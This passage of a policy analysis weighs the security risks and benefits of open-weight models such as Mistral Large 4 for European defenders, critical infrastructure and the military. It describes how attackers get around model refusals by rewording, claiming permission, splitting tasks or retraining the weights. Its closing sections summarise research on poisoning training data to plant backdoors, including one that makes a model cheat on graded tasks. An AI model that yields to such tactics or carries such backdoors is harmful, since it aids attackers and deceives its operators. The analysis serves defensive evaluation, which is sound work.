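They also offer stronger models than any available for download. Barry estimates that the best open-weight model trails the best closed models in cyber ability by six to seven months. A vetted defender can use a stronger model that also complies with defensive requests, which removes much of the advantage Mistral claims on CyberGym-E2E. If Hugging Face had enrolled in such a programme before July, it might not have needed GLM-5.2, although it would still have had to send the attacker's data to an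 outside company.

Whether this helps Europe depends on which organisations are admitted. Security Magazine lists Glasswing's partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. None is European, though Anthropic has since admitted organisations in other countries, including ENISA. A national agency, a large bank or the maker of widely used software can make a strong case for admission, but a town council or a small security consultancy would find it harder.

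The developer decides who gets access and can reverse that decision. The US government can also overrule the developer, as it did in June. A European government can ask for access on a defender's behalf but cannot guarantee that it will last.

Mistral also gives some users selective access. Before it released the weights of Large 4, it gave vetted partners and state authorities a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". Orange Cyberdefense is now getting a specialised variant, and its press release does not mention plans to publish that variant's weights. If Mistral keeps its best cyber versions private, European defenders will need its permission to use them, although European law would govern that access. They would be independent of Mistral only when using weights they had already downloaded.

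Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, argues that this independence is especially valuable in security. He told Ortiz (2026), in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*, that the new security workflows need a great deal of inference, and that open weights let companies build them without fearing that the model will suddenly disappear. The argument is stronger for urgent work. A bank that loses its model while reviewing old code can resume a few weeks later with little harm, but losing it halfway through a breach investigation gives the intruder more time.

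A bank with access to both kinds of model could therefore use the strongest closed one to search its code, and keep an open-weight model on its own machines for investigating breaches and for any work the closed model refuses. It would need to rehearse with the open model beforehand, on old incidents and known flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash looks like the better choice on current test scores. A bank that will not use Chinese weights has far fewer options, and Large 4 is the strongest of them.

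## The risk that released weights help attackers

A criminal can download Large 4 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as easily as a bank can. Critics of releasing such models argue that a model that can find and exploit software flaws gives attackers abilities they would otherwise lack. Anyone who has the weights can get around the developer's safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public. The critics conclude that the added harm outweighs what defenders gain from controlling a capable model themselves.

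The points about safeguards and recall largely apply to every open-weight model. The argument over Large 4 is mostly about what it adds to the models attackers already have, and whether it helps attackers or defenders more.

### How attackers use AI now

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert issued on 13 November, describes the AI hacking tool that worries officials most. A developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July 2026, saying it was for authorised security testing. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents turns it into commands for everything from scouting the target to copying its data. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user has to connect it to one.

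Attackers have used ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and energy companies, among others. In some intrusions, they gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. In South Korea, attackers stole roughly 67,000 people's personal information from financial institutions. In another campaign, they compromised customers of a cloud backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 further accounts.

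The European Commission was probably a victim too. Martin (2026) reports in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that the Commission noticed the first signs of an attack on 22 October. The Commission did not name the AI tool the hackers used, but POLITICO reported that the EU's incident-response team had identified it as ARTEX. The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data.

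Analysts who examined ARTEX installations controlled by attackers found mostly Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI says attackers prefer these models because they are capable and cheap, and show no obvious guardrails when the user presents the work as penetration testing. This is good evidence that attackers benefit from cheap models with weak safeguards, but weaker evidence that publishing weights helps them, because they can also use DeepSeek through an API, and ARTEX works with Claude and GPT models as well. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blames both "cheap, capable open models" and illegal resellers of API access. Keeping weights private therefore doesn't stop criminals from using a model, although it does let the provider close the accounts it catches.

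The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). But the attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The AI agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

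The FBI puts more emphasis on people with minimal technical skill, who can now attack several organisations at once. Both agencies can be right, because AI may be giving these people abilities that experienced criminals already have. A hospital that still uses an old password is at greater risk if ten times as many people try it. So far, AI has mainly given attackers more capacity to exploit known weaknesses. Whether it also gives them new abilities depends on how capable the models available to them become.

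### How capable downloadable models are

On 1 December, UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes tests of closed models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated company network for practising attacks). Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate route in for the models to find, and its security controls are stronger. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

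| OpenAI model | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

One GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before. At the median price, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts on networks like this one.

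Real attacks would be harder than this test, because nobody was defending the network and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than UK AISI had intended. UK AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary OpenAI customer could not expect the same results. The NCSC still called the result *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* (2026) and said that frontier progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

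Disabling the safeguards made the test particularly relevant to open weights. OpenAI can screen requests to Astra and close suspicious accounts. If someone published weights of equal ability, a criminal could run the model under the same conditions as the test, with no classifier and no provider monitoring its use.

It is uncertain how long open-weight models will take to match the best closed models on cyber tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the institute's latest estimate of the gap, which was four to seven months in July. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, in areas such as reverse engineering and breaking into websites, and also tested models on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched a closed model from February on the short tasks and one from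 November 2025 on the ranges. If the same gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, open-weight models of similar ability would appear between March and June 2027.

That date is an extrapolation, and UK AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April. Later evidence is mixed. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step network attack. Kimi K3 completed it about three months later, but succeeded only once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Open-weight developers may therefore reach a milestone quickly but take much longer to do so reliably.

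Low prices partly make up for a model's lower ability. UK AISI estimates that a long run on one of its ranges cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could make about 840 attempts with DeepSeek or 11 with Opus. DeepSeek did worse than the other two on The Last Ones, so many of those attempts would fail at the same point. But a criminal who doesn't care which organisation he breaks into can spread the attempts over hundreds of weakly defended targets.

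Large 4's place on this scale has to be inferred, because UK AISI had not published an evaluation of it by 26 October, almost three weeks into the public preview. Kimi K3, which offers an indirect comparison, scored ten points lower than Large 4 on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, so Large 4 is probably somewhat better at finding and fixing flaws in code. But breaking into a network requires other skills, and Large 4 did poorly on BB Arena's practice systems. It might occasionally get through a small, badly defended network, but it would almost certainly fail on Zero Energy, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

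Even stronger models may have difficulty with real software. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a Booz Allen study in which every model scored near the maximum against a planted flaw. Nine frontier models then all scored zero against a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. This suggests that high scores on planted flaws are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could find a new way into a bank. It doesn't show that models can't find real flaws, since Mythos has found thousands.

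### What Large 4 adds

The best reply to the critics is that releasing Mistral Large 4 added little marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what existing models and tools already allowed. Comparable Chinese weights were already public, so criminals could already get a capable model that no provider could switch off.

Large 4 also compares badly with DeepSeek on each of the three reasons the FBI gave for attackers choosing DeepSeek, so attackers who already use DeepSeek have little reason to switch. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats Large 4 on both the Cyber Index and BB Arena, so current evidence suggests it is more capable at cyberattacks. It also costs less than a third as much per task. In a test by Mistral, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused only about half of the malicious requests, while Large 4 refused nearly all of them.

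The same reasoning also reduces the benefit to defenders. A European bank could have downloaded DeepSeek before 29 October, so Large 4 gives the bank little new unless it objects to Chinese weights. Many European ministries and banks do object because they worry about tampering or future supply, while criminals seldom have such worries. The release therefore probably helped defenders more than attackers, although both effects were small.

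The marginal-risk defence, that a release adds little to what attackers can already get, is less convincing when every developer uses it. Z.ai can point to DeepSeek's models, Mistral can point to Z.ai's, and Moonshot can point to all of them. Each release may add very little to the one before, but together they could take attackers from a model that writes simple scripts to one that breaks into hardened networks. Mistral can reasonably reply that it controls only its own weights and that holding back would not have stopped the Chinese developers. A company whose open model was clearly ahead of all the others could not make that argument.

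### The 96.6 per cent refusal rate

Mistral cites Large 4's trained refusals as evidence that the model became safer as it became more capable. Mistral reports that the model refused an average of 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate the company measured among open models.

The requests came from the cyber-related parts of three public test sets. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests in ten categories, one of which is malware and hacking. StrongREJECT has about 300 forbidden questions and scores each answer by how useful it would be to a wrongdoer, because models that appear to comply often write nonsense. AgentHarm gives the model tools and harmful tasks that take several steps. Researchers published all three in 2024, so developers have had plenty of time to train their models on similar requests.

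A refusal rate of 96.6 per cent means that the model does not refuse 34 requests in every 1,000. If each attempt were independent, the chance of 20 refusals in a row would be 0.966 to the power of 20, or 0.50, so an attacker would have about a 50 per cent chance of getting at least one answer in 20 tries. The table applies the same calculation to the other models in Mistral's comparison.

| Model | Malicious requests refused (%) | Not refused, per 1,000 | Chance of an answer in 20 independent tries (%) |
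|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 96.6 | 34 | 50 |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 95 | 50 | 64 |
| Kimi K3 | 94 | 60 | 71 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87 | 130 | 94 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 84 | 160 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51 | 490 | nearly 100 |

Real attempts are not independent. If Large 4 always answered the same 34 requests and always refused the other 966, repeating a refused request 20 times would achieve nothing. But attackers seldom repeat a request word for word. They can reword it, claim to have permission, or divide the job into harmless-looking pieces, and each refusal may help them choose the next version. A persistent attacker could therefore succeed much sooner than calculated. UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals just by retrying the refused tasks a few times. In Cisco's study of eight open-weight models, attacks spread over several messages succeeded between 25.86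 and 92.78 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The highest rate was for an older Mistral model, Large 2.

The setting matters at least as much as the number of tries. In the Booz Allen study, one model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a related version with extra cyber training carried out the same task. Booz Allen concludes that a refusal in one setting does not show how a model will behave in another, according to The Next Web. Kimi K3, for example, refused 94 per cent of the requests in Mistral's test, but when UK AISI and CAISI told it to build exploits and attack a simulated network, its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

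Large 4's results show a similar contrast. It completed 79 per cent of the tasks on CyberGym-E2E, which include triggering real flaws, so it refused at most 21 per cent. Mistral says the model distinguishes defensive tasks from malicious ones, and the two results together support that claim when users are honest about their purpose. An attacker who describes the same work as defence would probably get the same help as a defender.

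An answer from a model is also not enough for a successful attack. The attacker still needs code that works on the target's particular software, a way in, and a way to avoid detection. A model that got each step right 95 per cent of the time and could not retry would complete a 32-step attack in only about one attempt in five. Agents can retry failed steps, which improves the odds, but each retry gives the target's monitoring software another chance to detect the attack.

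All this applies only to the model as Mistral released it. Someone who holds the weights can remove the refusals with further training, and UK AISI describes such safeguards as often easily reversible. The 96.6 per cent rate is therefore useful to a company that wants to stop its staff from casually misusing Large 4, but the refusals offer little protection against an organised group with its own hardware and an engineer.

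### Shieldstral and other safeguards

Mistral also offers a separate safety model, Shieldstral. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) announced it on 4 August, two months before the Large 4 preview. It is an open-weight classifier with 3 billion parameters that checks text and images and runs on a single chip with 16 gigabytes of memory. An operator could use it to screen both requests to Large 4 and its answers.

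Older classifiers sort content into fixed categories such as violence or fraud. With Shieldstral, the operator writes a policy in plain language, for example "Does this message ask for help breaking into a computer without permission?" The classifier treats the policy as a yes-or-no question. According to Mistral's technical description, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, it returns a single score on a continuous scale. The operator decides how high the score must be before the system blocks the message. A hospital could set a low threshold for its receptionists and a high one for its security team without retraining the classifier.

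But the classifier protects only systems whose operators choose to run it. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains that Shieldstral is only available self-hosted, not through a Mistral API. An attacker who downloads Large 4 can leave Shieldstral out. Even an honest operator struggles, as closed providers do, to tell defenders from attackers.

A developer could try to build the safeguard into the weights by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Users can't prompt a model to use a skill it never learned. UK AISI tested this approach on open-weight protein models and found it effective and selective, but it may not last if someone trains the model further. It suits cyber security less well, because the knowledge needed to exploit a flaw is largely the same as the knowledge needed to confirm and repair it. Mistral would have had to remove much of the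 capability it advertises to defenders.

### Staged release

Mistral offered Large 4 through a moderated API for 23 days before publishing the weights. A staged release like this lets the developer watch how people use the model, block abusive accounts and correct problems while it still controls every copy. As part of this testing, Mistral gave vetted partners and state authorities a less moderated version. Mistral described it as the same model, so much of its extra cyber ability was presumably already in the weights.

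The delay had some effect, since the refusal rate rose from 95 to 96.6 per cent between the preview and the final model. The delay would be more reassuring if Mistral had said what result would have stopped the release, but it announced on the first day that the weights would follow by the end of the month. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 has a similar weakness if the company spends the time mainly on refusals that a downloader can remove.

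A delay can also give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same model. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Four to seven months is far more useful than 23 days, because a software company can fix a serious flaw in three weeks but its customers may take months to install the fix. Large 4's delay also mattered less because attackers already had comparable models.

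Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor their use or withdraw the model. ARTEX shows how little it helps to take published code offline. Autumn-27 removed the original code on 8 October, after reports of abuse. By early November, researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the public internet, and modified copies, archived copies and a paid version existed. The weights of Large 4 are much larger and need expensive chips, so fewer people can run them, but one criminal group with a server could sell access to many others.

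Supporters of open weights reply that, after the American order in June, European hospitals and ministries want models that cannot be recalled. A developer that could recall a model from criminals could also recall it from a hospital. No licence can avoid this trade-off, because criminals ignore licences.

They can also argue that a published model becomes less dangerous with age. Defenders with newer models will find and fix the flaws that Large 4 can find, and after a few years it may be useful only against neglected systems. But old weights can also become more capable in practice. UK AISI has found that AI agents can solve harder tasks when they are allowed to use more computing power, and better tools could have a similar effect. A test before release, with the tools and computing budget of the time, may therefore underestimate what attackers can do with the model two years later.

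### Patching against attack

Whether releasing weights helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on how fast organisations install patches. A patch protects the computers that install it, but attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not yet updated. A model can help them compare the code and write the exploit faster. It can also help the software company find the flaw and write the patch, but it can do little to speed up installation at a hospital that must wait until the weekend to restart its systems.

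ExploitBench gives the model both the flaw and its patch, so it approximates the position of an attacker trying to exploit the flaw before organisations install the patch. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model that UK AISI and CAISI had tested as of July, could do part of this work but never completed a full exploit. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score suggests that open-weight models could eventually build full exploits, which would leave organisations much less time to install each patch.

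The number of patches is already growing quickly. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in early November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received patches for more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

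The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported three weeks later are consistent with this, because they used familiar weaknesses such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces. The agency said standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Defenders may be ahead for now, or attackers may not yet have turned this autumn's patches into working exploits.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to benefit more from AI than defenders, at least in the short term. In Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, he argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a target's server, but a bank that lets an agent change its payment system unsupervised could cause the outage it was trying to prevent. Chismon thinks autonomous defence is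 not yet mature enough to rely on, so people, who are slower than the attacking agents, still have to check the work.

His argument applies to AI in general, including closed models, so it doesn't show that releasing Large 4 was a mistake. The release added little to what attackers already had. It also gave some European defenders a model they were willing to run and let them investigate a breach without a provider's permission.

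The balance would be different if the released weights were as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. Attackers would be able to break into well-secured networks cheaply and without supervision, which no public weights are known to allow today. Defenders would gain less, because vetted organisations could already test their own systems with closed models of that strength. The exceptions would be organisations that could not get vetted access or that lost it in another cut-off. Regardless of what EU law required, a developer could reduce the risk by holding back the weights for several months while defenders used the model through a monitored API. Mistral's 23 days would be too short for most hospitals to install the resulting patches.

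## Running models in critical infrastructure and the armed forces

The EU's cybersecurity law NIS2, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), lists the sectors whose services the EU considers critical. ENISA's *Sectors in Scope* divides them into sectors of high criticality, such as energy, transport, banking, health and drinking water, and other critical sectors, such as food and chemicals. A company in a high-criticality sector normally counts as "essential" if it is larger than medium-sized, which usually means at least 250 staff, and as "important" if it is medium-sized. A grid company with 400 employees would therefore be essential, while one with 100 would be important. Both must manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents, but authorities supervise essential companies more closely.

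NIS2 does not cover public bodies that work in defence or national security, and the EU AI Act exempts military systems. Armed forces largely set their own rules for AI, although they need many of the same things from a model as a power company does.

### Advising and acting

A power company might use a model to read maintenance reports and suggest which transformer to inspect next. An engineer would have days to notice a wrong suggestion. But if the company let the model open circuit breakers itself, a mistake could black out a district before anyone had read the alert. Similarly, an army would have more time to catch a mistake by a model that summarises intelligence reports than by one that steers a drone towards a target.

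Advice can turn into action if people stop checking it. An operator who has accepted 300 good recommendations may not read the next one properly. In May 2026, Arthur Mensch acknowledged under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence that the more a tool does for people, the less they think. He said that about ten designers at Mistral work on keeping users alert (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

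The most detailed official advice on this subject is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which is voluntary. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as valves, turbines and traffic signals. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote the advice with eight other agencies, including Germany's BSI and the Dutch and British cybersecurity centres, but not France's ANSSI.

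The agencies use the Purdue model, a standard map of industrial networks, to show where AI belongs. Levels 0 and 1 are the sensors, valves and local controllers. Levels 2 and 3 are the systems staff use to supervise a process or a whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are the office networks. Companies typically use small predictive models at levels 0 to 3, for example to spot a bearing that is about to fail. They use large language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data exported from the plant. Mistral Large 4 would therefore normally run on the office networks rather than in the control room.

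The agencies state that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial systems. The models can produce plausible but false statements, and engineers cannot easily trace why a model gave a particular answer. Models may also respond too slowly for equipment that has to react within a fixed time.

### What the operator needs

A model in a critical service has to be available when staff need it and keep sensitive data private. Its weights must be the ones the operator tested, and its behaviour must be reasonably predictable. The operator also needs updates, and someone has to answer for failures. The table shows how far an operator can meet these requirements by running the model on its own machines.

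| Need | When the model advises | When the model acts | What self-hosting provides | What the operator must do itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Staff can usually work without it for a day | It must respond in time or hand over to a safe fallback | No supplier can withdraw it | Pay for spare servers, backup power and night staff |
| Confidentiality | It may read patient files or network diagrams | It may also read live sensor or position data | Requests stay on the operator's machines | Control access and watch for insiders |
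| Integrity of the weights | Tampering produces bad advice | Tampering produces bad commands | A copy that outsiders cannot silently replace | Check the copy on arrival and guard it |
| Predictable behaviour | Staff may catch errors | Errors take effect at once | A version that changes only when the operator changes it | Test it and limit what it can do |
| Updates | Most can wait | Each needs testing before use | Control over timing | Find, test and install them |
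| Responsibility for failure | Lies mainly with the staff who use the advice | Lies with the operator or commander | Very little | Assign it in advance and buy support |

Self-hosting helps most with availability and confidentiality, which dominate the political debate, and much less with predictability. A model with fixed weights can still give different answers to the same question, because most systems choose each word partly at random. Engineers can switch off most of this randomness, but the model will then repeat its mistakes more consistently.

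Self-hosting may even make it harder for an operator to hold anyone else responsible when a model fails. The MIT licence, on which Mistral based the licence for Large 4, disclaims all warranties. A hospital that downloads the weights and installs them itself therefore has nobody to sue if they fail. Mensch told the inquiry about a paid alternative, in which Mistral installs its software on the customer's machines and charges licence and service fees, while the customer pays for the chips and storage. The hospital can then call Mistral for support, but it again depends on a supplier for that support.

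### Keeping a model away from the controls

CISA and its partners recommend that an industrial plant send data outwards to the AI system and give that system no standing connection back into the control network. If an attacker takes over the model, it then can't reach the equipment directly. The agencies also want operators to limit AI control of equipment when no person is involved, and to keep a way to return to ordinary automation or manual operation. Staff have to practise manual operation, or they will have lost the skill by the time the AI fails.

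The agencies illustrate the approach with a fictional company that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. It aims to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The main risk they list is replacing parts too early. This is a good first use of AI because a wrong prediction costs money but doesn't directly endanger anyone, as long as the company keeps its existing safety checks.

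False alarms could still make the model useless. Suppose a company has 200 generators, two of which will fail next month, and the model correctly flags both. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 198 healthy ones, about 10 of its 12 alarms will be false, and engineers would soon ignore them all. The agencies therefore tell operators to compare the rate of false alarms with how often real faults occur.

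They also advise operators to demand that suppliers of industrial equipment list the AI components inside, make the equipment able to run without a permanent internet connection, and provide a way to switch the AI features off. Open weights make offline operation easier to obtain, but buyers still have to ask for it, because an equipment maker can build an open-weight model into a product that stops working without the maker's cloud service.

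### How an air-gapped deployment works

An air gap is the strictest form of self-hosting. Moving a model onto the disconnected machines takes several steps:

1. Staff download the weights and the software that runs them onto a connected machine, and record the version and source.
2. They compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the one the developer published.
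3. They scan everything for malicious code. The weights should be in a format that can hold only numbers, because some older formats can run a program when someone opens the file.
4. They carry the files across on a dedicated drive or send them through a data diode, a device that physically lets data flow in one direction only.
5. They test the model on a copy of the real system, using their own past cases, before anyone relies on it.
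6. They repeat all of this for every update.

At 8 bits per weight, Large 4 would take a little over two hours to pass through a one-gigabit-per-second diode, but testing takes far longer. A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the developer released, so it does not protect against a hidden fault in the developer's own version.

An air gap delays security patches for the software around the model. Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, told the same parliamentary inquiry in April that about 50,000 software flaws become public every year and that attackers exploit a third of them on the day of publication, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026). Attackers can't easily reach an air-gapped machine to exploit these flaws, but a drive can carry an infection across the gap, as the Stuxnet worm showed at an Iranian nuclear plant in 2010.

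A complete air gap also makes a model much less useful. A model that helps grid staff interpret alarms, for example, needs live data. One-way transfer is a workable compromise. The control network sends readings to the model, and a person reads the model's advice and decides what to do.

### What SecNumCloud certifies

An organisation that rents its servers has to trust the company that runs them. For sensitive work, the French state relies on SecNumCloud, ANSSI's security qualification for cloud services. ANSSI added most of the protection against non-European law in version 3.2, dated 8 March 2022, according to the version history in its *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022).

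ANSSI's *SecNumCloud pour les fournisseurs de services cloud* describes four steps to qualification. The cloud company submits an application, then agrees on an evaluation strategy. An ANSSI-approved evaluation centre examines the service, and ANSSI makes the final decision. The qualification lasts at most three years, with annual surveillance audits, according to the certification body LSTI. Strubel says there are 1,200 checks, including some on the provider's nationality, capital and governance.

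Protection against foreign law combines technical, operational and legal measures: the provider isolates its systems from others, only its own staff may work on the machines behind the service, and only European law applies to it. The provider may use foreign technology. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales runs on Google technology, has a three-year qualification from ANSSI (2025). According to Strubel, French staff there can access the source code and inspect and test each update before installing it. Google has no access to the data and no part in daily operations, so it can't switch the service off.

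Google could still stop sending updates. Strubel said a long interruption would be a major problem for any cloud, because security deteriorates quickly without updates. He added that nobody has a solution to a general loss of American or Chinese technology. He also pointed out that SecNumCloud doesn't protect customers from the cloud provider. The provider can usually read data while processing it, which is why ANSSI insists that the provider be European.

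Strubel is sceptical of schemes that award points for sovereignty, such as the one Germany favours. A service could score well overall and still be fully exposed to foreign law, and he regards that exposure as a yes-or-no matter. This seems right for the risk of being cut off, since a service that can withstand most foreign orders can still be stopped by one. A points system is better suited to slower problems, such as dependence on one supplier's prices.

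SecNumCloud qualification does not cover how a model behaves, so a qualified cloud could host a model that invents drug doses or writes insecure code and keep its qualification. ANSSI's *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* covers the architecture around a language model, but it also leaves out data quality and model performance.

Strubel told the inquiry that no existing method can give AI the kind of security guarantees that ordinary software gets. When a model behaves strangely, investigators often can't tell whether someone attacked it or it malfunctioned. Developers have to retrain the model to correct its behaviour, with uncertain results, because a simple patch won't work. ANSSI is working on evaluation methods with researchers at INESIA, France's AI security institute.

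French operators "of vital importance", a legal category that includes major power and transport companies, must use SecNumCloud for any critical system they put in the cloud. Public bodies still buy modest amounts of cloud services. According to a government answer to the Assemblée nationale, they bought €84 million worth through the main public buying agency in 2025, of which €22 million went to SecNumCloud services.

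Some Mistral models already run on SecNumCloud-qualified machines. Deun announced in *OUTSCALE enriches its offering with Mistral Embed & Mistral Medium on SecNumCloud* that two were available from Outscale, a French cloud company. DINUM (2025), the French state's digital directorate, set up a trial of Mistral's proprietary models in government software until June 2026, using dedicated SecNumCloud machines at Outscale. This gave the state protection from American law, but it still needed Mistral's permission to use the models because they were proprietary.

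### Poisoned training data

An operator who has secured the machines still has to decide whether to trust the model's weights. Developers train models on text from the public web, where an attacker can publish documents that teach the model a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents this takes. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing some normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They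 then gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger.

With 250 poisoned documents in their training text, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training text, but the extra clean text did not weaken the attack.

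Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data. At the 0.1 per cent used in previous work, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could write 250 documents in a few days. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned finished models by training them further on a smaller set of examples. In that test, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

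The study does not show that any model now in use has a backdoor. Its largest model was about one-eightieth the size of Large 4, and producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than writing subtly insecure code. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. The team also didn't test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. But a model that produced gibberish on command would still be a serious problem in an emergency control room that relied on it.

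### Backdoors that clean data brings out

Most operators will never train a large model from scratch, but many will fine-tune one on their own documents. A careful operator might first test a contractor's dataset by training a small model on it and looking for odd behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a poisoned dataset can pass such a test yet create a backdoor when mixed with clean data.

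In one experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these poisoned lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 harmless lists written for other users, the model answered in German on 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists without the harmless ones produced German at most 4 per cent of the time.

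That experiment relied on an unusual effect, in which a model passes on a habit to a copy of itself through unrelated data, but the next one did not. The researchers fine-tuned models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and got an obsolete nineteenth-century name. At most 10 per cent of the models' later answers to Michael sounded as if they came from the nineteenth century. After the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users got names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 77.3 per cent in a small Google model.

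The effect was weaker, though more worrying, for harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tasks under an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. A model trained on these examples alone gave harmful or hostile answers 6.7 per cent of the time under that instruction, about the same as an untrained model. When clean examples were mixed in, the rate was 15.7 per cent. The rate didn't rise under a normal instruction.

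According to the paper, the model cannot learn from the poisoned data alone whether the strange behaviour goes with the trigger or the task, because the two always appear together. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger show that the behaviour depends on the trigger. Unrelated clean data didn't create the backdoor.

The experiments used small models and light fine-tuning, so nobody knows how strong the effect would be in Large 4. But an army or a bank might plausibly do what the experiments describe and buy a dataset, check it separately, and mix it with its own clean records in the same format. Testing the finished model with the names, dates and document types that staff use would be safer, though such tests can't cover every possible trigger.

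### How far European origin helps

Choosing a European model helps most against deliberate sabotage by the developer or its government. Mistral's managers are subject to French law, a court can order them to hand over records, and one proven backdoor could destroy the company. A French ministry has none of this leverage over a developer in Beijing.

A model's European origin helps much less against a stranger who plants poisoned documents on the web, because European developers train on the same web as everyone else. Good filtering might catch the documents, but a buyer can't judge Mistral's filtering while its training data stays private. A buyer can search the training data of Apertus, the open Swiss model, but the number lists that Clarke and colleagues used would look harmless to almost anyone. European origin also doesn't protect against poisoned data that an operator adds later.

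Attackers can also get in through the software around the model. A Chinese model and a French one may well run on the same open-source software, with the same flaws. Strubel described recent attacks in which intruders infiltrated the communities that develop open-source components and planted malicious code. He complained that shoppers can trace the meat in a sausage but software buyers usually can't trace the components of a program. EU law will soon require makers of digital products to list those components, and ANSSI wants the same for AI.

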